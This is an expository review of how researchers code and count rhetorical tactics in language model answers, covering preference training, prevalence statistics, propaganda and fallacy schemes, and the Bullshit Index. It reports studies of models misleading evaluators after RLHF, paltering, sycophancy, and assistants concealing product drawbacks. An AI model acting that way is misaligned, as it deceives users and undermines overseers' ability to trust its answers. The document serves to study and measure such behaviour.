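# Coding Schemes and Prevalence Estimates for Rhetorical Tactics in Language Model Outputs

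## How tactics in model answers are counted

A rhetorical tactic is a recognisable way of making a claim more acceptable to a reader, whether or not the claim is true. Language models' answers contain many of the tactics people use to persuade each other. An answer may appeal to unnamed experts, flatter the person who asked, or list a product's strengths and omit its faults. To count tactics, researchers collect answers, mark the tactics in them using a written list of definitions (a coding scheme), and report each tactic's prevalence, which is the share of answers marked as containing it.

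Much of the interest in these counts comes from a suspicion about how developers train the models, so this section begins with a short account of that training.

### From base model to preference training

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, developers adjust the network's numerical weights to reduce its prediction errors on a very large text collection. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later training stages, calls this state "knowledge without behavior".

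Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. People write good answers to a set of requests, and developers train the model to reproduce them. Preference training then uses people's judgments about which of several answers they like better. Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026) describes its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a one-stage alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

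Fine-tuning normally precedes preference training because, according to *Value Drifts* (2025), that order makes training more stable and the final model better. The full sequence varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints, or saved copies, that developers of several open models have published. The developers of OLMo 2 7B ran supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right, rather than from preferences. For Apertus 1.5 8B, reinforcement learning came before DPO. Developers often skip preference training for models meant for reasoning or agent work, according to *What Broke & Why*.

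A comparison of a model before and after preference training should use the starting model as its baseline, meaning the model just before that stage, which may already have been fine-tuned. Outside researchers can examine the starting model only if its developers publish it, as *Olmo 3* (2025) did for every stage, or if the researchers do the preference training themselves.

Training on approval can reward a persuasive wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a human judge with limited time rates it correct, and the score used in training, which usually comes from a reward model that imitates the judge. People short of time overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or agreeable, and a reward model that imitates their verdicts can pick up the same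 weakness. If a judge prefers one of two wrong answers, correctness cannot explain the choice, and training will push the model towards whatever made that answer look better.

Their programming task shows how much human approval can differ from correctness. In a pilot, the evaluators mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore built a crude score based only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. For programs from Deepseek-Coder-7B in 2024, this score correlated more closely with the evaluators' verdicts (r = 0.59) than full correctness did (r = 0.49).

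Wen and colleagues found that preference training made wrong answers more convincing to their evaluators. But approval and accuracy don't always conflict. Türkoğlu cites 2022 results in which InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, added information absent from the text it was given at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3. It is safer to assume that a high preference score doesn't show whether answers are truthful, and to measure truthfulness separately.

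### Tactic, falsehood and misleading effect

An answer's wording determines whether a tactic is present. A tactic can be present even if the claim is true and no reader is misled. People easily confuse these three questions, partly because the names of many tactics sound like accusations.

"Every major medical body advises against smoking" is an appeal to authority and also a decent reason to stop. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) coded 3,563 conversations in which a persuader (GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or another person) argued for one of two answers to a reasoning question. They classed appeals to authority as content strategies, along with mathematical proofs, and put false and misleading statements in a separate deception category. Persuasion can also serve a true conclusion. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they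 unfold using large language models* (2026) reports the strategies a model used while arguing people out of conspiracy theories.

An answer can also mislead with true statements. Researchers call this paltering, and it usually works by leaving out important facts, so someone checking the answer sentence by sentence would find nothing to correct. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o-mini: "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of the high risks. *AVCORP* (2026), a scheme for identifying deception, has a similar code called strategic omission, for a true account whose missing facts lead the reader to a false conclusion.

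A false statement doesn't always lead to the wrong conclusion. One question in the Jones experiments was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. While arguing for the correct answer, GPT-5 repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height on a 57 mm ball as about 0.15 mm, when the right figure is around 0.04 mm. A participant who accepted the argument left with the right answer but perhaps a wrong idea of Everest's relative height. The two models made a false statement in 7% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer.

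A coder can often identify a tactic from the text alone, but establishing falsehood requires a reference answer or a fact-check, and establishing a misleading effect requires readers. Jones and colleagues measured the effect by recording each participant's answer and confidence before and after the conversation, while Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' verdicts with known correct answers. An unverified claim, which is a confident assertion made without evidence, should not be counted as a falsehood because it may be true. Paltering is especially hard to code because Liang and colleagues define it partly by an intention to mislead, which a coder cannot observe in the text. A count of weasel words (vague qualifiers and unnamed sources that let a writer avoid a firm claim) therefore measures how often a model uses them, not how often they mislead readers.

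### The steps behind a prevalence figure

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The template fits counts of tactics well, with a share as the amount, a tactic as the concept, and usually answers or conversations as the instances.

The first step is to define the population, and a useful definition names the model version, the kind of question and the period. Chouldechova and colleagues expect researchers to vastly overestimate the prevalence of a behaviour in typical use if they take their sample from adversarial testing, where people deliberately try to provoke bad answers. In the Jones data, false statements appeared in 51% of the conversations with GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 as persuader, but the experimenters had instructed the models to defend a wrong answer in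 about half of those conversations, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary chat.

Researchers then choose a sample. They can draw answers at random from a log of real use, which serves as the sampling frame, or generate answers for the purpose. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, generated conversations to audit GPT-5.5 for deception. They crossed six kinds of deceptive behaviour with four types of situation, such as a user who starts from a false premise, and wrote five scenarios for each combination, which gave 120 conversations. Equal numbers make the situations easy to compare but do not reflect how often each one arises among real users.

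The researchers must then choose the unit of analysis, the piece of text that receives a code, which might be a marked stretch of words (a span), a sentence, a whole answer or a conversation. Jones and colleagues coded whole conversations, so a conversation with one flattering remark counts the same as one with flattery in every message. The choice of unit can greatly change the prevalence estimate. If 60 of 200 answers contain a single sentence with weasel words, and every answer is ten sentences long, the prevalence is 30% of answers but only 3% of sentences.

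Before researchers can code for a tactic, they must turn a loose idea of it into a rule. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) distinguishes the background concept (for example, everything people might mean by "flattery"), the systematized concept (one explicit definition), the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. These distinctions help when two studies disagree, since they may have defined the tactic differently or applied the same definition differently. The rule must also rely on something observable in the text. Fogliato and colleagues merged invented sources and misrepresented sources into one code because a transcript rarely shows which occurred.

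To check for coding errors, researchers usually have two people code some of the same units independently, then compute how far they agree beyond chance. When a language model codes most of the text, researchers also compare its codes with human ones. Jones and colleagues had two authors code a validation set before GPT-5.5 tagged the full collection.

The last step is to divide the number of units with the code by the total number coded. The result depends on which units the denominator includes. The *ASSERT* procedure leaves out any conversation in which none of its criteria could apply, and a study that kept such conversations would report a different rate.

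### A worked example

Suppose researchers randomly sample 200 of the answers one model gave to health questions in one month, and coders find weasel words in 60 of them. The prevalence is 60/200, or 30%.

Another random sample of 200 answers would have given a slightly different number. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n the number of units. Here it is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or about 0.032. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 23.6% to 36.4%. The 95% means that if the researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true share, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Halving the width of this interval would take four times as many answers.

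The textbook formula, the Wald interval, works tolerably at 30% but badly near 0% or 100%, and many tactics are rare enough for this to matter. If the coders had found no weasel words in the 200 answers, it would give an interval of zero width, as though the tactic never occurred. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) compares several alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards one half as if about four extra units had been added, half with the code and half without. For 60 in 200, the Wilson interval is 24.1% to 36.7%, almost the same as the Wald interval. For 0 in 200, it runs from zero to about 1.9%, which is much more believable than zero width.

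Both intervals cover only sampling error, not coding errors. Suppose a careful second reading shows that 20 of the 60 marked answers contain no weasel words, and that the coders missed none in the other answers. The share in the sample is then 20%, well outside the original interval.

Errors also accumulate when a study reports the share of answers with any tactic. Fogliato and colleagues show that if a coder wrongly applies each of k codes at a rate α, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong code is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With ten codes and a 2% error rate on each, about 18% of answers with no tactics would be coded as having at least one. Adding codes to a scheme can therefore raise the reported share even when the model hasn't changed.

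In the *ASSERT* audit, the deception rate for the same GPT-5.5 conversations depended on which model scored them. Claude Opus 4.7 marked 20% of them as deceptive, GPT-5.5 marked 18% and Grok 4.3 marked 5%. The first two figures are close partly by luck, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both marked only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them marked.

The interval also doesn't account for an unrepresentative sample. If the 200 health answers all came from questions about dietary supplements, where the evidence is thin and hedging may be reasonable, then 30% estimates the prevalence for supplement questions and could be far off for health questions in general. The simple formula will also usually produce too narrow an interval when the 200 answers consist of ten answers to each of 20 questions, because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. Statistical adjustments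 exist for this clustering, though Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard one still performs poorly in small samples. These adjustments don't correct for a badly chosen pool of questions. Coding another 2,000 answers about supplements would narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to the prevalence for health questions in general.

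## Labelling fallacies and propaganda techniques

Researchers who code model answers have borrowed heavily from lists of persuasive tactics that are much older than language models. The people who compiled those lists had other purposes, such as training debaters or warning newspaper readers, and those purposes still affect which tactics have a code.

### Lists for speakers, citizens and salespeople

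Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, describes three means of persuasion: the character a speaker projects (ethos), the emotions a speech arouses (pathos) and the argument itself (logos). He was teaching people to speak well and regarded none of them as a fault. He dealt with faults in *On Sophistical Refutations*, which describes thirteen ways an argument can seem to refute an opponent without doing so. Six of these, such as using one word in two senses, depend on language, while the other seven, such as assuming the point at issue, do not. He had in mind formal debates in which one person questioned another and tried to draw him into a contradiction.

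The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, founded in New York in 1937, set out to teach ordinary Americans to recognise seven propaganda devices: name calling, glittering generalities (attaching a vague virtue word to a cause), transfer (borrowing the prestige of a respected symbol), testimonial, plain folks, card stacking and band wagon. Card stacking, the device closest to paltering, means selecting facts or falsehoods to make the best or worst possible case. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) quotes the Institute's 1938 definition of propaganda, which covers only expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions". Requiring intent makes sense for citizens discussing a known campaign, but for coders it has the same drawback as defining paltering by intention.

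Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, was more forgiving of many of the same patterns. In *Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning* (1996), he described common forms of everyday argument that give a provisional reason to accept a conclusion, and attached critical questions to each to help people evaluate it. In his argument from expert opinion, a claim is plausible because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. The questions include whether the person is an expert in that field, whether other experts agree, and whether the claim rests on evidence. Walton thought citing an expert was often reasonable.

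The psychologist Robert Cialdini studied salespeople, fundraisers and others who persuade people for a living. *Influence* (1984) explains their success with six principles: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. He later added unity, for appeals to a shared identity. The principles describe how listeners react, so a coding scheme based on them has to define which wordings count as attempts to produce each reaction.

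Suppose a model's answer cites a cardiologist. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis would have called this a testimonial, Cialdini would expect it to make the reader more compliant, and Walton would ask whether other cardiologists agree. A code named "appeal to authority" could follow any of these approaches, so readers can't tell from the name alone what the coders counted.

### Eighteen techniques in news articles

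*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) turned older lists of propaganda techniques into a coding scheme for spans of text. Earlier researchers had often labelled every article from a propagandistic outlet as propaganda, including the neutral ones. There was also no settled list of techniques. Clyde Miller of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis had listed seven, a rulebook by Anthony Weston at least 24, and Wikipedia 69. The counts differed partly because a broad definition in one list could cover several narrower ones in another.

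The researchers chose eighteen techniques that occur in journalism and that an annotator can judge from the article alone. They left out card stacking, the omission of inconvenient facts, because an annotator cannot detect it without comparing the article with other sources. This rule made annotation practical, but it meant that a scheme many later researchers adopted does not cover the selective use of facts.

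The corpus consisted of 451 articles from 48 outlets. Of these, 372 came from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources, had classed as propagandistic. Professional annotators used a flowchart that first separated faulty reasoning from emotional appeals. Two annotators marked each article independently. They often disagreed, so they settled the final spans with a third person.

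The finished corpus contains 7,485 marked instances. The table gives the two most common techniques, followed by those most relevant to factual answers.

| Technique | Definition | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Using words with strong emotional implications | 2,547 | 34.0% |
| Name calling or labelling | Labelling a target as something the audience fears, hates or admires | 1,294 | 17.3% |
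| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem larger, better, worse or less important than it is | 571 | 7.6% |
| Doubt | Questioning the credibility of someone or something | 562 | 7.5% |
| Causal oversimplification | Assuming one cause where there are several | 233 | 3.1% |
| Appeal to authority | Presenting a claim as true simply because an authority supports it, with no other evidence | 169 | 2.3% |
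| Black-and-white fallacy | Presenting two options as the only ones when there are more | 134 | 1.8% |
| Red herring | Introducing irrelevant material that diverts attention | 48 | 0.6% |
| Bandwagon | Urging people to join in because everyone else is doing so | 17 | 0.2% |
| Obfuscation, intentional vagueness, confusion | Using deliberately unclear words that readers can interpret as they like | 17 | 0.2% |

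Loaded language and name calling account for just over half of the instances. Repetition is third with 767, although the researchers consider that figure inflated because annotators marked the original wording as well as each repeat. The last six techniques in the table include many of the kinds of bad argument that might appear in a factual answer, and together they make up only 618 instances, or 8.3%.

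These shares are proportions of all labelled instances, so they don't measure how common each technique is in the text. The corpus has about 35 instances for every 100 sentences, but a sentence can contain several. In the test set, a rule that marked every sentence as propaganda was right 23.9% of the time, so about 24% of those sentences contained a technique. The ranking also depends on counting instances rather than the amount of text they cover. Loaded language has 15 times as many instances as appeal to authority but covers less than three times as many characters, because its average span is 24 characters long, compared with 131 for appeal to authority.

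More importantly, the figures come from articles published mostly by strongly partisan outlets, including 133 from one site, Freedom Outpost. A high rate of name calling in these articles gives little reason to expect a high rate in a chatbot's answers about blood pressure.

### Fourteen techniques, then twenty-three

Da San Martino and colleagues revised the scheme for SemEval-2020, part of a series of competitions in which organisers release labelled text and teams build systems to label more of it. They worried that the systems would have too few examples of the rarest techniques to learn from, so they combined red herring, straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's claim) and whataboutism (answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy) into one label. They also combined bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum (discrediting an idea by linking it to a hated group) and dropped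 obfuscation and vagueness, which left fourteen techniques.

The enlarged corpus had 536 articles and 8,981 instances, and loaded language was again about twice as frequent as name calling. Merging rare codes makes sense in a competition, but it makes individual tactics harder to count. A high count for the combined bandwagon code could mean many appeals to popularity or many comparisons with extremists. The organisers dropped the category closest to weasel words because it was rare in news, but that doesn't show how often language models use it.

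SemEval-2023 brought back vagueness as a technique and again listed straw man, red herring and whataboutism separately. Its scheme has 23 techniques in six groups. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) defines the groups, and the table condenses those definitions.

| Group | Definition | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
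| Attack on reputation | Targets a person, group or thing instead of the topic, to undermine its credibility | Name calling or labelling; guilt by association; casting doubt; appeal to hypocrisy; questioning the reputation |
| Justification | Supports a statement with an explanation or appeal | Flag waving; appeals to authority, to popularity, to values, and to fear or prejudice |
| Distraction | Takes attention away from the main topic or argument | Straw man; red herring; whataboutism |
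| Simplification | Excessively simplifies causes, consequences or choices | Causal oversimplification; false dilemma or no choice; consequential oversimplification |
| Call | Encourages readers to act or think in some way without giving an argument | Slogans; conversation killer; appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, confusing or exaggerated language to affect readers emotionally | Loaded language; obfuscation, vagueness or confusion; exaggeration or minimisation; repetition |

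Researchers have since used the six groups beyond news. Labruna and colleagues had five language models analyse arguments for each group and score each argument's persuasiveness from 1 to 10. The arguments came from sources including Reddit debates, charity appeals and a dataset partly written by models. *ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the groups to detect disinformation and added five emotions and six narrative roles to the persuasion scheme.

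The groups are less suitable for coding factual answers. Taken literally, the definition of justification covers any statement with a reason attached, which includes most good explanations. The individual techniques are narrower, so coders should probably record those and total them by group afterwards.

The steep skew in the news counts has persisted in later data. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) assembled about 48,000 English and Arabic texts coded with the 23 techniques. At least one technique appeared in 28.0% of the English texts and 63.7% of the Arabic ones. Among texts containing any technique, the three most frequent covered 67.0% in English and 94.8% in Arabic. The Arabic collection includes about 5,700 social media posts about the Israeli–Palestinian war, so these figures don't establish a difference between the languages. They suggest that a study with 23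 codes may have enough examples to estimate only three or four of them precisely.

### Fallacy datasets

Researchers interested in reasoning built separate collections of fallacies. The LOGIC dataset, which Jin and colleagues released in 2022, has 2,449 examples in 13 classes. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023) names educational sites such as Quizizz and study.com among the dataset's sources. It lists the classes as ad hominem (an attack on the person), ad populum (an appeal to popularity), equivocation, circular claim, false dilemma, false causality, faulty generalization, appeal to emotion, intentional fallacy, deductive fallacy, and fallacies of credibility, relevance and extension.

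The examples in LOGIC come from teaching material, so they tend to be short and clear, and nearly all of them are fallacies. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) had to add valid sentences from an unrelated dataset to test whether a system could tell fallacies from sound statements. LOGIC is therefore useful for practising the labels, but it cannot show how often a fallacy occurs, and a coder who had practised only on LOGIC would have little experience of leaving a sentence unmarked.

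Several classes include more than their names suggest. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) counts shifting the burden of proof, moving the goalposts and "no true Scotsman" (rescuing a generalisation by disowning the counterexamples) as intentional fallacies. Shifting the burden of proof matters for factual answers because it is a way to defend an unverified claim, as in "no study has ever disproved this". Reporting only the rate for the whole class hides how often this tactic occurs.

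Sorting the classes into broader families is also difficult. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) uses four families, namely relevance, defective induction, ambiguity and presumption, but leaves out three classes because the right family for their examples was mostly unclear. One of the three is LOGIC's fallacy of relevance, even though one of the families is also called relevance.

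Datasets often use different names for the same fallacy. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* compares five datasets that use four lists of labels, with 5, 15, 13 and 9 entries. Unifying the definitions reduced these 42 entries to 28 distinct types. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) merges several taxonomies into ten types.

Coding schemes can also define the same label differently. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) gives the definitions for one of the five datasets, which contains climate claims from the news. In that dataset, the authority code applies only when the cited authority lacks relevant expertise. If a model's entire answer is "The World Health Organization says the measles vaccine is safe," a coder should mark it as an appeal to authority under the 2019 propaganda definition, because it offers no other evidence,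 but leave it unmarked under the climate definition. Two studies could therefore correctly report very different rates of appeals to authority in the same answers.

Even with one clear list, a passage can reasonably take more than one label. "My grandfather smoked every day and lived to 95, so smoking can't be that harmful" generalises from a single case and also treats one outcome as evidence about a cause. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) designed the *MAFALDA* dataset for disagreements over labels. They merged earlier fallacy datasets under a unified taxonomy, annotated part of the material by hand and explained each annotation. Their method allows several alternative labels for one span, and a system gets credit for matching any of them.

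This is a fair way to score a system, but it leaves the prevalence of each fallacy uncertain. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a clear hasty generalisation, and 20 more contain a passage that could be either a hasty generalisation or a false cause. The prevalence of hasty generalisation is then between 10% and 30%, depending on how the researchers label the doubtful cases. A study that requires one label per span will report a single number in that range without showing that the doubtful cases could have been labelled differently.

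### Tactics that imitate evidence

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derived its list of strategies from text, unlike the schemes described so far, which began with a list and applied it to text. The researchers took 214,646 claims in 51 languages that fact-checking organisations had reviewed between January 2019 and April 2024. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o named up to five tactics in each claim. This produced about 28,000 different descriptions, which two of the researchers consolidated into 48 strategies.

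Guo and colleagues then compared their 48 strategies with the 23 SemEval techniques. They judged that 13 techniques had a direct counterpart among the strategies and seven had a partial one. Loaded language, for example, matches emotional appeal only partly, because a claim can arouse emotion by describing a frightening scene in neutral words. The other three techniques (appeal to hypocrisy, red herring and conversation killer) had no counterpart.

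The match is much worse in the other direction. Guo and colleagues name fifteen strategies with no equivalent among the SemEval techniques, including fabrication, cherry-picking, lack of context, misleading statistics, unverified claims, false attribution, anecdotal evidence and scientific jargon. Their mapping omits 25 of the 48 strategies, but this count slightly overstates the gap because it includes scapegoating, which the 2019 propaganda scheme explicitly included under causal oversimplification.

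Some of the unmatched strategies are very common in the fact-checked claims.

| Strategy | Share of claims | Counterpart among the 23 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 64.7% | Partial |
| Appeal to authority | 50.2% | Direct |
| Appeal to fear | 30.0% | Direct |
| False attribution | 23.7% | None |
| Cherry-picking | 20.4% | None |
| Lack of context | 11.4% | None |
| Unverified claims | 11.3% | None |
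| Vagueness | 7.1% | Direct |
| Misleading statistics | 3.4% | None |
| Scientific jargon | 1.3% | None |
| Fabrication | 1.2% | None |

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the material. The SemEval scheme describes rhetoric in news, which may be accurate, whereas misinformation often distorts or fakes evidence. The 2019 rule that annotators must judge a technique from the article alone is probably just as important. Annotators can recognise name calling from the words themselves, but a misleading statistic may look like a sound one until someone finds the original data, and an invented journal article looks real until someone searches for it. A coder using the SemEval scheme could mark a sentence citing the invented article as an appeal to authority, but would give the same code to a sentence citing a real one.

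Partisan writers can also persuade without much evidence, because many of their readers already agree with them and respond to insults and slogans. A person who asks a model a factual question usually wants evidence, so a weak answer is more likely to persuade if it resembles a well-supported one, for example by including precise figures, technical terms and references. Guo and colleagues code details that create an impression of thorough research as "specificity", which occurred in 4.3% of the claims. Good factual answers also contain precise details, so a coder who marked every one would mostly be counting good practice.

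Coders can label evidence tactics if they have the right information. The climate dataset includes cherry-picking (selectively presenting partial evidence) and evading the burden of proof (making a claim without evidence or a supporting argument). Its two annotators read passages that experts at the website Climate Feedback had already identified as faulty, along with the experts' written comments explaining the faults. A comparable study of model answers would need a fact-check or reference answer for each one, which would be slower and more expensive than marking loaded words.

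That requirement also affects how reliable the new percentages are. Recognising cherry-picking requires some idea of what the claim left out, so the 20.4% figure depends on what GPT-4o knew or assumed about the subject. The limit of five strategies per claim could also reduce the counts for less obvious ones. Fact-checkers choose suspicious claims to review (76.3% of these were false, and only 4.3% true), so the figures do not estimate how often the strategies occur in ordinary writing.

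The choice of categories affects which tactic ranks as most common. Among the 48 individual strategies, emotional appeal leads appeal to authority by more than 14 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also sort most of the strategies into 13 groups, partly following Cialdini. Their authority group combines appeal to authority with false attribution and scientific jargon, and it appears in 65.2% of claims, slightly ahead of emotional appeal at 64.7%. Cherry-picking is in the commitment and consistency group because it is thought to exploit people's wish to stay consistent with their existing beliefs. It accounts for most of that group's 26.6% total, but a reader who saw only the total would be unlikely to guess this.

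A scheme derived from misinformation may also lead coders to doubt correct answers. Guo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the believability of claims about events after October 2023 on a seven-point scale. When they gave it a description of the persuasive strategies, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. Adding a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not make a claim false reversed the drop. GPT-4o-mini showed no such drop, but a codebook for model answers could sensibly include the same reminder.

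The 48 strategies also come from single claims, not from conversations. Guo and colleagues found all of Cialdini's seven principles except reciprocity, which they suggest needs an exchange between people. A model does have an exchange with its user and can respond to the user's mood, opinions and previous messages, whereas a claim circulating online usually has no particular reader. Neither the 23 techniques nor the 48 strategies include a code for flattering the user.

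## Coding schemes built for language model answers

Two groups of researchers have written coding schemes specifically for language models' answers. In 2025, Liang and colleagues based theirs on the philosophical idea of indifference to truth. In 2026, Jones and colleagues developed theirs by reading conversations in which a model tried to change someone's mind, and they included a code for flattery.

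### Four codes for indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit* (1986), used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. On his account, a liar has to keep track of the truth to say the opposite, while a bullshitter doesn't. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West described common forms of bullshit in *Calling Bullshit* (2021), and Liang and colleagues adapted their categories into four codes. The examples in the table come from answers by GPT-4o-mini.

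| Code | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text that seems persuasive but has no factual or practical content | A car's "style, charm, and adventure" |
| Paltering | Literally true statements that mislead by leaving out something essential | A fund's past returns, without its high risks |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids a specific claim or responsibility for it | "Studies suggest our product may help" |
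| Unverified claim | A confident assertion without evidence | A delivery system "enables significant reductions in delivery time" |

Liang and colleagues also list sycophancy, meaning insincere flattery and agreement, as a form of bullshit, but they did not count it.

OpenAI's o3-mini applied the four codes, following instructions more specific than these definitions. For weasel words, the instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could", as well as passive constructions and anonymous authorities. Careful writers use the same words to express real uncertainty. "This drug might make you drowsy" is accurate if the drug makes some patients sleepy, but a coder that followed the list literally would mark it as containing weasel words. A rate measured this way probably includes some honest hedging.

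The researchers used three collections of prompts. One of them, Marketplace, has 1,200 shopping scenarios in which a customer asks an assistant about three products. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of each product's features, sometimes with gaps. For one experiment, the researchers made three versions of each scenario, 3,600 in total, in which the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unspecified in the table entry for the cheapest product. They chose the cheapest product because customers would most like to find the feature there, so an honest answer would often disappoint them.

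Liang and colleagues wrote the second collection, BullshitEval. It combines 100 assistant roles with four contexts and six questions to make 2,400 scenarios. The context may describe a product's strengths, describe its weaknesses, leave an important feature unspecified, or be missing. The user may ask for an overview, the main features or a recommendation, raise a worry, ask about a feature nobody has mentioned, or ask a leading question that invites agreement. In one scenario, the assistant is a car salesperson trying to sell a used car with engine misfires. Rates from BullshitEval therefore partly describe models told to sell something, and they could be much higher than the rates in answers to ordinary factual questions.

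The third collection, from an earlier study by Fisher and colleagues, tests political neutrality. It contains 48 statements about universal rights, 3,000 prompts about political opinions, 6,000 more that add a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint, and questions about 17 conspiracy theories in good-faith and bad-faith versions.

Liang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after preference training. They also tested six other models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, under different prompts. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

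### The Bullshit Index

The four codes describe an answer's wording and content, but Frankfurt's definition concerns the relation between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. Liang and colleagues therefore added a separate measure, the Bullshit Index. They ask the model whether a statement is true and record the probability it assigns to "yes" as its first token. This probability, p, stands for the model's belief. A second language model then reads the answer given to the user and records whether it claims the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Over many statements, the index is

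BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true. r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim, where claim takes only two values, true or false.

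Suppose three models have the same beliefs about four statements but make different claims to users.

| Statement | Belief | Sincere model's claim | Lying model's claim | Indifferent model's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | True | False | True |
| B | 0.8 | True | False | False |
| C | 0.2 | False | True | False |
| D | 0.1 | False | True | True |
| Correlation (r) | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
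| Bullshit Index | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The consistent liar scores as low as the sincere model because its claims depend just as closely on its beliefs, only in reverse, and the formula takes the absolute value of r. A low index therefore doesn't show that a model is honest, and anyone using it should also report r.

Unlike the four codes, the index can separate indifference to the truth from honest error. If a model wrongly believes that a phone supports 5G and tells the customer so, a coder with the product table could mark an unverified claim. The index would stay low if the model usually reported what it believed, even when it was wrong. However, the index describes a set of answers, so it cannot label any single answer.

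The formula also gives no result for a model that tells every customer "yes". Such a model makes no negative claims, so μ₀ is undefined, yet the model may be as indifferent to truth as any other. In Marketplace, the model reading the answers could also choose "uncertain", and Liang and colleagues don't explain how they fitted this third option into a formula that allows only two. They acknowledge that first-token probability may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

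The index means something slightly different in BullshitEval, where Liang and colleagues used only scenarios with a known drawback and recorded whether the assistant disclosed it. Silence therefore counted the same as denial. A model that has read the scenario should also believe nearly all of the drawbacks are real, so there is little variation in belief to correlate with disclosure.

The published BullshitEval results also contain an inconsistency. The paper reports both r and the index for two models under three kinds of prompt: a plain prompt, one that asks the model to reason before answering (chain of thought), and one that asks it to serve both the user and an institution (principal-agent). None of the reported index values matches what the formula gives for the reported r.

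| Model and prompt | Printed r | Printed index | Index from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | −0.48 | 0.952 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | −0.45 | 0.955 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, principal-agent | −0.42 | 0.958 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, plain | −0.13 | 0.987 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | −0.42 | 0.958 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, principal-agent | −0.43 | 0.957 | 0.57 |

All six printed values equal 1 − |r|/10, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point, either in the correlations or in calculating the index. If the index values are right, the two models' disclosures were almost unrelated to their beliefs, and the prompts changed little, as the paper concludes. If the correlations are right, the models tended to disclose a drawback less often the more strongly they believed in it, and GPT-4o's index fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when it reasoned first. The preprint listing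 for Liang and colleagues shows a single submission, dated 10 July 2025, and the project website cites the same preprint, so neither shows which column is correct. It is best not to cite these six values until the error is resolved.

### Whether bullshit requires intent

Liang and colleagues treat language models as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and they define paltering on that assumption. Other writers disagree about whether a model can intend anything.

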